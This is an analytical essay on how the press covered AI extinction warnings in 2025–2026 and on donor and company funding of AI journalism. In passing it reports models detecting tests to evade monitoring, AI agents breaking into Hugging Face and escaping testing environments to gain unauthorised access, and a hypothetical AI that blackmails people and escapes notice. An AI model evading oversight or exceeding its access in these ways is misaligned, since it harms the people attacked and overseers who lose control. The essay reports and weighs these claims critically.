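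The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in the Times Literary Supplement, agreed with the authors that nobody knows how to make AI reliably safe and that governments should worry more, but he objected to their certainty. He argued that their story depends on a long chain of improbable events (the AI builds a weapon, blackmails people, escapes notice), and that such chains hardly ever happen. Mowshowitz replied that an AI would try several plans at once and keep others in reserve, rather than rely on a single chain of events.

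As a hypothetical illustration, a plan with five steps, each with an even chance of success, works about 3 percent of the time, but with twenty such plans, the chance that at least one works is 47 percent. This holds only if the failure of one plan does not make the next less likely to work, and Marcus expected people to fight back once they knew they were under attack. The dispute depends on how much warning a failed attempt would give and how quickly governments would respond. Mowshowitz added that, even if Marcus was right, a large chance of losing was reason enough not to build such a system.

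Other reviewers spent more time on the authors than on the argument. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual and complained that it did not define its terms. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out that the book defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20, according to Mowshowitz's earlier collection, *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. In the New Statesman, Watkins's *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025) traced Yudkowsky's fears to a horror of death, quoting the eulogy he wrote for a brother who died at 19. Watkins also wrote that there was "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time", which repeated the old misreading of the Time essay. The psychological portrait, even if accurate, has no bearing on whether superintelligence would kill anyone, and Watkins admitted to being unable to say whether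 AI one day would.

Yudkowsky and Soares responded to the charge of exaggeration by saying they meant every word. An advertising campaign for the book used the slogan "we wish we were exaggerating". Soares told Samuel that he disliked even the phrase "existential risk", because someone in a car heading for a cliff would shout for the driver to stop rather than discuss "gravity risk".

### The October call for a ban

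On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement of about thirty words calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed "safely and controllably". This went much further than the 2023 pause letter, which called for a six-month halt, and the similarly short extinction statement of May 2023, which proposed no policy. It was milder than Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal because it did not say how governments should enforce the ban.

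Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Bannon, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. That range made it hard to dismiss the demand as the project of one party or of the effective altruists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the May 2023 statement but did not sign this one. That was to be expected, because it asked their companies to give up something they were trying to build. Several headlines, including the Guardian's, led with Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, who also signed. Their names, like Musk's in 2023, brought the statement to people who would not otherwise have read about it, but were not evidence that it was right.

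### Dates and a story

Newspaper readers in 2023 had learned that prominent people feared AI could cause human extinction, but not when or how it might happen. *AI 2027* supplied a year and a sequence of events. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares declined to name a year but illustrated how extinction could happen with a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Polls from 2025 do not isolate the effect of either work, so it is uncertain how much either changed what the wider public expected.

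A date makes a warning easier to remember and test. But if the prediction doesn't come true by then, people may reject the whole argument, even though when superintelligence arrives is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubted that superintelligence was imminent but still recommended the book, because he agreed that building one with the present level of understanding would be "a profoundly dangerous act".

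Stories pose a different risk, because added detail can make an event seem more likely. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although a break in relations for any reason must be at least as likely as one that follows an invasion. The invasion supplied a cause and made the break easier to imagine. Details such as the spies at OpenBrain in "AI 2027" and Sable's virus in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" may likewise make extinction seem more likely to readers, even though each added detail makes that exact scenario less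 likely.

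## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Within a week, American network news programs were leading with the possible extinction of humanity. Coxon had spent three years, most of them at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He was not famous like Musk or Hawking, and he had not helped to found the field as Hinton had.

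### The thread and the reply

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by ...", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that his argument was more specific than most summaries of it. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake.

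Coxon explained himself further in interviews. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that AI models were becoming harder to monitor because they can detect when people are testing them. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company "under pressure to race" would have to cut corners. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported that he said on CNN that present AI was no threat to civilisation, but that how fast it was improving itself frightened him. I. J. Good described this self-improvement loop in 1965, and it drives the plot of *AI 2027*.

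Evan Hubinger replied to one of Coxon's posts 83 minutes after it appeared. He leads Anthropic's alignment science, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) also reported that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low.

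Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from others in the industry who agreed. Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that it had been his job to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He said he did not know how likely he thought literal extinction was, but he called the pace "frankly terrifying". Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

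### From X to network television

Broadcasters quickly picked up the story. On 9 September Coxon spoke to Anderson Cooper on CNN and, as The Daily Wire noted, to Bret Baier on Fox News. The same evening Hinton discussed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's Newsnight, and PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) spent 7 minutes and 11 seconds on the story, in an interview with a Wall Street Journal reporter. In a later interview, CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026), Coxon said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'", a film that AI researchers had spent a decade asking journalists to leave out of their stories.

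The heads of the companies then joined in, which may have kept the story from fading after the interviews. In July, employees of several AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Semafor counted more than 1,200 signatories at the time, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei published an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded the same day, according to the chronology in AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (2026), a hostile blog post that its author kept updating. By 14 September the press was reporting that all three wanted a slowdown.

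This was a real change for Altman and Amodei, who had not signed the October 2025 call for a ban. But a public call for a slowdown has little effect on a company until someone makes it and its rivals slow down, and each of the three men could call for one while his company kept building AI.

On 14 September NBC's morning programme Today opened with "Doomsday warning!" The presenter Savannah Guthrie told viewers that the country's leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown, "saying humanity itself is at risk". She asked Josh Tyrangiel of the Atlantic how worried people should be, and he said, "Extremely worried." The next evening ABC's World News Tonight began with President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a high-IQ president. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) quotes both openings.

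Trump had sounded different in July, when he floated further controls on AI after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Other politicians did not divide neatly by party. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", The Next Web reported in *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

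ABC opened by framing the story as a quarrel between a president and three executives. Viewers heard two sides, but neither included a scientist with a technical reason to doubt the warning, although such scientists were available. Mark Daley, an AI researcher and the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, told CTV News that he did not share Hubinger's estimate and was less worried about extinction than about harms people were already experiencing. He still thought Coxon's concerns were reasonable.

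### The 10 percent figure

In the posts that news organisations quoted, Coxon gave a date but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for a different period, the ten years ending in September 2036. Both men described the same fear, and within two days some reports had combined their statements into a forecast that neither had made.

The clearest example is the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. The article's first sentence correctly credited Hubinger and gave his ten-year period. Careful writers made the same mistake with the date. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an article about how little the number meant, quoted Hubinger's words "within the next decade" but a few paragraphs later described his figure as the chance that AI would destroy humanity "by 2030".

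If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10 percent chance by September 2036 would mean only about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger did not say how he would spread the risk, and someone who expects superintelligence soon might put much of it in the early years. But readers who saw "10 percent by 2030" were reading a claim that could easily be more than twice as strong as his.

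Coxon later gave the figure himself, on the celebrity-news programme TMZ Live on 11 September. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) paraphrased him as believing there was a 10 percent chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies did not get things in check. The interview came three days after Hubinger's post, so Coxon may have been repeating his colleague's number. Chen's headline appeared the day before the interview, so the interview does not justify it. The interview does make ABC's wording harder to judge. On 15 September the anchor David Muir attributed the "greater than 10% chance" to "a former AI researcher". That description fits Coxon, since Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, but "greater than" and "kill all humans" were Hubinger's words.

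Hinton's comment also became firmer as others repeated it. *‘Really scary’: Experts weigh in on viral warning* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), a CTV report, said that when Newsnight asked Hinton about the estimate, he would not call it unreasonable but warned that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Zeteo omitted this warning and reported that Hinton had called 10 percent a reasonable estimate.

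Some critics thought Hubinger should not have given a number at all. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argued that most people, including journalists, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Daley said he was unsure where the figure came from and suspected it was "thrown out for effect".

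Gold is right about how the number sounds. But Hubinger had written "I personally think", and without a figure readers would have had only the word "could", which covers everything from one in a million to near certainty. The figure is a useful measure of how worried someone in his job was, though not of how worried other people should be. His estimate was also more unusual than it looked, because it was for the death of everyone within ten years. The median of 5 or 10 percent in the late 2023 survey of AI researchers also covered outcomes short of extinction and was not limited to ten years. Amodei's September 2025 estimate of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe included severe job disruption and dangerous misuse, according to The Washington Times (2026).

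His post also said that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. This was not a forecast, and as head of the relevant team he was about as well placed as anyone to know. Most headlines used the 10 percent figure instead, although reporters could have checked his statement with his colleagues and asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind whether they had a plan.

### Advertising and coordination

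Coxon anticipated the most common objection, writing in the thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) argued that it served the industry's purposes anyway. He wrote that talk of doom helps companies overstate what their software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them from competitors, and lets executives distance themselves somewhat from their own decisions. He complained that the press had built the whole story on comments from chief executives and the feelings of a man who had worked at Anthropic for four months.

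In reply, Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He would have received some of the shares if he had stayed two more months, until November, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. AkitaOnRails was therefore too quick to scoff that Coxon had given up next to nothing because none of the shares were his yet. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which is a fairer objection, although someone trying to raise their value would be unlikely to accuse OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

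The advertising theory also does not easily explain Hubinger's announcement. Even if a company wanted the public to think its product dangerously powerful, it is hard to see why it would want its head of alignment science to say that it has no plan for controlling the next version. The warnings did not obviously help share prices either. Natasha Lennard (2026), who was suspicious of the executives' motives, acknowledged in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks had fallen during the week of warnings. The chief executives, who joined in later, may still have seen an advantage in regulation that they could help to write.

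Bode also misdescribed the claim, writing that Coxon mainly feared that software had "gone sentient" and was already contemplating killing every human being. Coxon had told CNN that current AI was not a threat to civilisation, and his argument was about what companies might build next. The same confusion of sentience with danger had followed the LaMDA story in 2022, but this time it came from a critic of the coverage.

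David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, went further and called the episode a "psyop" on the podcast All-In. According to AkitaOnRails, he cited as evidence that Coxon's account had almost no followers before the thread, and that The Wall Street Journal published its story about the resignation about 18 minutes before the thread appeared. He also said that three advocacy groups promoted the thread within 15 minutes, including the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*. Two of the three, he said, had received money from a fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had also led an early investment in Anthropic.

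If Sacks had these facts right, they show that Coxon planned for publicity and that sympathetic organisations helped him get it. Coxon more or less admitted the planning on CNN, where he said he had originally meant only to quit but then decided that his resignation should do some good. OpenAI had also briefed selected journalists in advance about GPT-2 in 2019, and wanting to publicise a warning is enough to explain why someone would talk to a newspaper first. Sacks's evidence does not show that either company arranged the resignation or that Coxon and Hubinger did not believe what they wrote. Sacks also opposes much of the regulation that the warning might encourage.

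On 25 September the news site Pirate Wires reported on an email dated 9 September in which a communications agency tried to book interviews for Coxon. The agency also represented Eliezer Yudkowsky and the leaders of MIRI. Also on 9 September, Baier asked Coxon on Fox News whether he had worked with any third parties, and Coxon answered "not at all". The email makes that answer look incomplete at best, though he may have given it before the agency became involved. The email was written the day after the thread, so it is weak evidence that the agency was involved in the thread.

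*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, appeared in Prospect magazine in October. Ball was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about where the claims came from and had assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He noted that when Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable", the Newsnight presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." He thought the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate for years by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivating the myth of the genius inventor.

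Ball is right that training language models does not make someone an authority on extinction. Reporters should have explained that the argument came from Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a small movement with its own donors and beliefs, since a viewer who heard only that Hubinger worked at Anthropic would not have learned this. But the origin of an argument does not determine whether it is sound, just as Sacks's career does not determine whether he is right about Coxon. Hinton and Christiano had both moved towards the warning from more hopeful positions, which would be surprising if it were only a doctrine that insiders absorb when they join.

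### Panic, present harms and missing answers

The Fox News column that quoted NBC and ABC accused both networks of selling fear and giving viewers "forecasts, not facts". Guthrie's opening was dramatic but accurate, because developers had called for a slowdown, citing a danger to humanity. Tyrangiel cited a real event, the attack on Hugging Face, to support his alarm. Fox's own programmes were not obviously calmer. The day after the thread, Baier interviewed Coxon about AI taking over the world.

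In the Intercept, Lennard objected that talk of extinction was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that AI was already causing. She found the timing suspicious because the executives began to warn of something beyond anyone's comprehension just as people of different politics were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. The people CTV interviewed on the street in Toronto did not seem to have been distracted from those harms. Chloe McLean, 21, complained that AI was taking jobs and also said that systems breaking out of their testing environments were "starting to have a mind of their own". A few passers-by are weak evidence, but it was natural for them to treat both concerns as reasons to distrust the same companies.

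Other journalists thought the coverage left people frightened and unsure what to do. *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), in the Irish Times, carried the standfirst "Media coverage of the AI debate leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, for Fortune, Forlini (2026) described an arts reporter in her group chat who asked what anyone was supposed to do about the impending apocalypse. Forlini found no answer in Coxon's posts. He had named no project to shut down, no law for Congress to pass and no leader who should resign, and he had offered no emails or screenshots showing that executives had ignored a warning sign.

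Coxon's interviews partly answer this. He told Baier that countries had no choice but to cooperate, because an arms race would be disastrous, and he told CNN that AI companies were "begging to be regulated". But a senator who agreed with both statements would still not have known what to put in a bill. The lack of documents is easier to explain. If Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, he had no scandal there to expose. His complaint was that competition would lead careful people to take risks later, and leaked emails are poor evidence about the future. In that case, it was rather harsh of him to write that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thought that taking part in the race was itself irresponsible.

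TMZ and others called Coxon a "whistleblower", which added to the disappointment because a whistleblower normally reveals something hidden. The companies' chief executives had already signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" days before Coxon's thread. Coxon mainly reported that people inside the companies were more frightened than they sounded, and his colleagues' replies supported him on that.

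### Why this warning spread further

Coxon's first post had nearly 160 million views on X by the evening of 10 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with posts about earlier resignations. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, and his post drew roughly 1 million views in two days.

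Lichtenberg went too far in treating 100 million views as 100 million accounts, because a view is one display of a post and the same person can produce several. The comparison with 2023 is also poor, since Hinton's warning spread through the New York Times and television, not through a post of his own, and no common measure of attention covers both episodes. But Coxon drew more than twenty times as many views as Leike on the same network with a similar message, and the way views are counted can't explain a difference that large.

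Inside knowledge alone cannot explain the gap, since Leike and Sharma had it too and Leike was far more senior. But other insiders responded differently this time. In earlier cases, a company could say little when a departing employee spoke out. Here Hubinger, a manager who was staying, agreed within hours and added a figure short enough for a headline. When Zeteo recorded the numbers, Hubinger's reply had more views than the post it answered.

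The July attack on Hugging Face probably helped as well. In 2018 Kelsey Piper had to illustrate the danger with simulated creatures that cheated at jumping, and in 2025 the best-known examples were still fictional. By September 2026 reporters could point to AI agents that had broken into another company's computers. PBS reminded readers that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced, about a week apart, that their models had left testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Forlini thought the incident had pushed anxiety about AI to a new high. It made losing control of AI easy to picture, although people noticed and stopped the break-in, which was far less serious than human extinction.

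Lichtenberg put more weight on data centres, which were hardly a political issue when Hinton left Google. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who already resented the companies over electricity bills had a reason to listen to an employee who called those companies reckless. This would also explain why Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning, attracted so little notice. The account is plausible, but it is based on the order of events, and nobody asked the people who shared Coxon's post whether they cared about data centres.

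The agreement of rival chief executives came too late to explain the first wave of coverage, because the thread had already passed 150 million views when Amodei published his essay on 12 September. It does help explain why the story was still growing in its second week, when NBC and ABC led with it. Trump's remarks also helped the story grow, by giving political reporters a reason to cover a subject previously left to technology reporters. The congressional elections were two months away, which may have made politicians quicker to comment. But Cruz and Sanders were responding to a post that had already spread widely, so the elections are more likely to have prolonged the story than to have started it.

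Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cited the availability cascade, a concept from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Something as trivial as which accounts happen to share a post in its first minutes can start a cascade. Sacks's three advocacy groups would fit this description well even if there was no psyop. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

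Nobody seems to have published a count of the airtime or articles about extinction that month, so the claim that this was the largest such episode rests on views of a single post and the prominence of the programmes that covered it. The attention did not last long. On 24 September, sixteen days after the thread, Bode was already writing about the "tail end" of the news cycle. He said Coxon had marked it by returning to Fox News to praise Trump as someone who could make a deal with China. In an essay published online on 7 October for Prospect's November issue, Ball treated the panic as recent history and asked why it had happened.

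## Donor and company money in AI reporting

On 4 October 2026, Semafor reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit it described as "close to the AI safety movement", would spend $10 million on journalism and was about to start paying newsrooms to cover AI (Tani, 2026). The first recipient was *Machine Gods*, a podcast about AI that NPR (2026) had announced on 16 September. Its hosts were Kevin Roose, formerly of the New York Times, and Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer. Roose said that most coverage of AI was "either cheerleading or doomsaying".

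Donor and company funding of AI reporting raises two suspicions. The first is that donors who fear human extinction pay for stories that make readers more afraid of AI than the facts justify. The second is that AI companies, which also fund newsrooms, pay for stories that go easy on them or exaggerate how powerful their products are. A frightening story about superintelligence could be evidence for either suspicion, since some critics think extinction talk is itself marketing. Counting alarming stories therefore cannot show whether money influenced them, or whose money it was.

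### The Tarbell Center

The center takes its name from Ida Tarbell, the reporter whose investigation of Standard Oil in the early 1900s helped turn the public against the company. It grew out of Training for Good, a charity with roots in effective altruism, and has raised money since 2022. Its main programme gives early-career journalists training, a stipend of up to $50,000 and a nine-month placement in a newsroom. Fellows have worked at outlets including Time, MIT Technology Review and NBC News. The programme appeals to newsrooms because they get a reporter on a difficult subject and someone else pays the salary.

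Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists just under $26 million in donations from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that Bryan Walsh joined from Vox, gave $23.1 million, or 89 percent. Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million, the EA Infrastructure Fund about $593,000 and the Future of Life Institute $150,000. The database only covers money from people and groups connected with AI safety, so it probably overstates their share of Tarbell's funding. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists donors outside AI safety, such as the foundation of the economist Robert Shiller and his wife. But Tarbell would clearly be much smaller without Coefficient Giving, and its staff know what their main donor cares about without being told. Tallinn's money is harder to classify as donor or company money because he was an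 early investor in Anthropic.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that it had two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. According to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Tarbell also names every donor who gives more than $10,000, leaves fellows in control of their reporting, and asks newsrooms to tell readers about its support. In a listing on the jobs site Idealist, Tarbell says it chooses whom to fund on merit and understanding, "not ideological alignment".

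Like Vox's rules, these protect individual stories but have little effect on who is chosen to write them. Tarbell also owns Transformer, an AI policy publication that describes itself as editorially independent and had more than 11,000 subscribers in April 2026. That month it advertised for a head of audience, whose duties would include helping reporters and editors with headlines and framing. The successful candidate would "take the possibility of transformative AI seriously" and want to help decision-makers steer its effects. This requirement was mild and applied to Transformer, not to the fellowships, but a journalist who thought talk of transformative AI was mostly hype would have had little reason to apply.

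### The grants to NPR

Tarbell has promised to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. According to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, the first two grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods* and $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence desk to expand its coverage of how AI affects politics, money and power. Other newsrooms had until 11 December to apply for the remaining $9.3 million or so.

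The new fund is much larger than Tarbell's earlier grantmaking. According to Abu-Fadel, Tarbell had committed only about $400,000 in the previous four years, in grants of between $1,000 and $20,000. (That figure must leave out most of the fellows' stipends, since eight stipends at the full rate would have used it up.) The new grants will normally be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few may run to millions. This weakens the firewall between Tarbell and the newsrooms somewhat, even if everybody respects it, because a programme that needs $480,000 has to consider whether the donor will renew, which is much less of a concern for a newspaper that once received $20,000 towards an investigation.

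*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists priorities that include scrutiny of the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, China, the labour market, AI's "transformative potential" and explainers. Extinction is not on the list, though explainers could well cover it, as Kelsey Piper's did at Vox. Most of the listed subjects suit a reporter who cares about present harms at least as well as one who fears superintelligence.

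Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions. The two hosts call their approach "AI realism". *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) quotes them as having "always resisted being doomer journalists", because coverage that leaves room only for panic can make people feel hopeless. Their first episode was partly about AI agents that misbehave, and in the second they interviewed two safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired.

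Newton and Roose placed themselves between sceptics such as Gary Marcus, who doubt that language models will lead to anything like superintelligence, and people who want the government to spread AI as fast as possible. They also promised to take warnings of catastrophe from AI company employees seriously. Marcus could fairly complain that a show with money from the AI safety movement had put him at one extreme and the movement's main concern near the middle. But Roose had reported such warnings sympathetically in the New York Times in 2023 and 2025, well before this grant. Tarbell seems to have found a journalist whose outlook it already liked.

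NPR's announcement in September named the hosts' talent agency but did not mention Tarbell. The grant may not have been final by then, and Tarbell announced it before the first episode.

### OpenAI's complaint and the critics of Tarbell

The best-known dispute about Tarbell concerned a story about OpenAI's legal tactics, not extinction. In the autumn of 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas as part of the company's court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the subpoenas intimidation. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC because the reporter was a Tarbell fellow. According to Tani, the company was frustrated by who had paid for the story, not by the reporting.

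OpenAI had identified a real conflict of interest, since the Future of Life Institute was both one of the critics in the story and one of Tarbell's donors. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* noted that NBC had disclosed this. The institute's recorded gifts come to less than 1 percent of Tarbell's money. The subpoenas were real regardless of who paid the reporter, but NBC might not have had anyone free to write about them without the fellowship.

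That example shows the difference between two kinds of influence that critics often conflate. A donor can affect what a story concludes, for instance by getting a reporter to leave out a sceptic. A donor can also affect which stories are written, by paying for a reporter who would otherwise cover something else or nothing at all. Tarbell denies the first kind. The Washington Examiner quotes it as saying that neither Tarbell nor its donors have editorial control over what fellows write. The second kind is the purpose of the fellowship, since donors would have little reason to give $26 million for AI journalism that would happen anyway.

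Tarbell had cited its "strict firewall" between funding and what fellows write. In a comment on the NBC affair, Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied that Tarbell had already exercised its influence by selecting the fellows. A firewall doesn't resolve this objection, because Tarbell selects fellows before they write the stories it is meant to protect. Selecting them on merit, as Tarbell claims to do, would resolve it, but outsiders could check that claim only by comparing accepted and rejected applicants.

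### Money from OpenAI

OpenAI has given newsrooms about as much as Tarbell has raised. Richard Tofel, who once ran the business side of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, called OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) put its cash grants to US newsrooms at $25 million over the past few years, many times what Microsoft and Google gave. Some of the money came from OpenAI's own fund, and much of the rest came through two intermediaries, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, both of which have been Tofel's consulting clients. Anthropic had not given anything comparable.

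Tarbell funds reporting about AI, while much of OpenAI's money supports local news and helps newsrooms use AI. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give the American Journalism Project another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, over two years. Tom Rubin, who handles OpenAI's dealings with publishers, said the company did this because such partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". Tofel thought OpenAI almost certainly saw the spending as public relations, and that it might also hope to weaken demands for regulation and taxes.

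A local paper that covers schools and road works seldom has a chance to favour OpenAI in its coverage, but it does have to cover the dispute over data centres. Tofel named no newsroom that had softened a story, and he has seen many editors stay independent of their funders. But he worried that larger gifts bring a larger temptation "not to bite the hand offering it". He advised newsrooms to tell readers when money came from an AI company, even through an intermediary, and to spend more on investigating such companies.

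His concern has some precedent. According to a Pulitzer Center article, technology companies' earlier grants to news organisations often went to regions where the companies faced the most pressure from regulators. This suggests the companies hoped for something in return, but it doesn't show that they got it. Tofel also recalled that Facebook and Google cut back their support once it no longer served them. Newsrooms that remember this may be careful not to offend OpenAI, or may decide that its money is too unreliable to be worth any favours.

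Licences create a different interest from gifts because they are contracts. In May 2024, Vox Media and The Atlantic each announced an agreement that lets OpenAI use their journalism in its products, and neither published the price. Axios also has a deal with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, told the Columbia Journalism Review that if the payment feels like "a fair transaction price, you say yes". The New York Times instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles without permission to build their AI systems. In October 2026, Tofel said that OpenAI and its competitors were still newsrooms' adversaries in such cases, and that the stakes "may be existential for newsrooms".

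Readers of almost any large American outlet may therefore wonder whether it has a stake in how OpenAI fares. A publisher with a licence gains if OpenAI can afford to renew it, and the Times gains if judges and the public come to distrust the company. Vox and the Times usually disclose these ties in their stories about OpenAI, so readers can allow for possible bias, but the disclosures don't show how much to allow for.

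Neither lawsuits against AI companies nor deals with them explain much of the coverage of extinction risk. The Times put Kevin Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot on its front page ten months before it sued OpenAI, and reported Geoffrey Hinton's warning seven months before the suit. The Atlantic published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* more than a year after it signed a deal with OpenAI. These are only a handful of prominent articles, and they would not reveal subtler effects, such as an editor never commissioning an investigation.

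Owning an outlet gives OpenAI a more direct route to favourable coverage than funding one. In April 2026 it bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) put the reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, several times what OpenAI had given newsrooms in cash. TBPN had a small but valuable audience and covered the industry in the relaxed manner of a sports show. Viewers have more reason to expect soft coverage from TBPN than from a grant-funded newspaper, because an owner can hire and fire the people on air.

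### Comparing funded and unfunded stories

A good way to test either suspicion would be to compare stories that Tarbell or OpenAI had paid for with unfunded stories on the same subjects from the same outlets. People who did not know which stories were funded would code the tone, the choice of experts and the errors. If the fellows' stories were more alarming, the researchers would need to read what the same reporters had written before their fellowships. A change would suggest that the money had affected their conclusions. If their earlier stories were just as alarming, the difference would reflect Tarbell's choice of fellows, deliberate or not. For licences, researchers could compare how an outlet's coverage of OpenAI changed after the outlet signed with how coverage changed over the same months at outlets that did not sign.

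The closest thing to such a comparison for Tarbell is a Manifund review by Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the AI safety lab Apollo Research, whom several Tarbell journalists had interviewed. Hobbhahn wrote that they had read the paper they were asking about, made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist, and often asked critical questions. He added that by better articles he did not mean ones that agreed with him. The review is useful evidence about accuracy, but Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time. Someone interviewed for a story is also badly placed to judge whether it was too favorable to his field.

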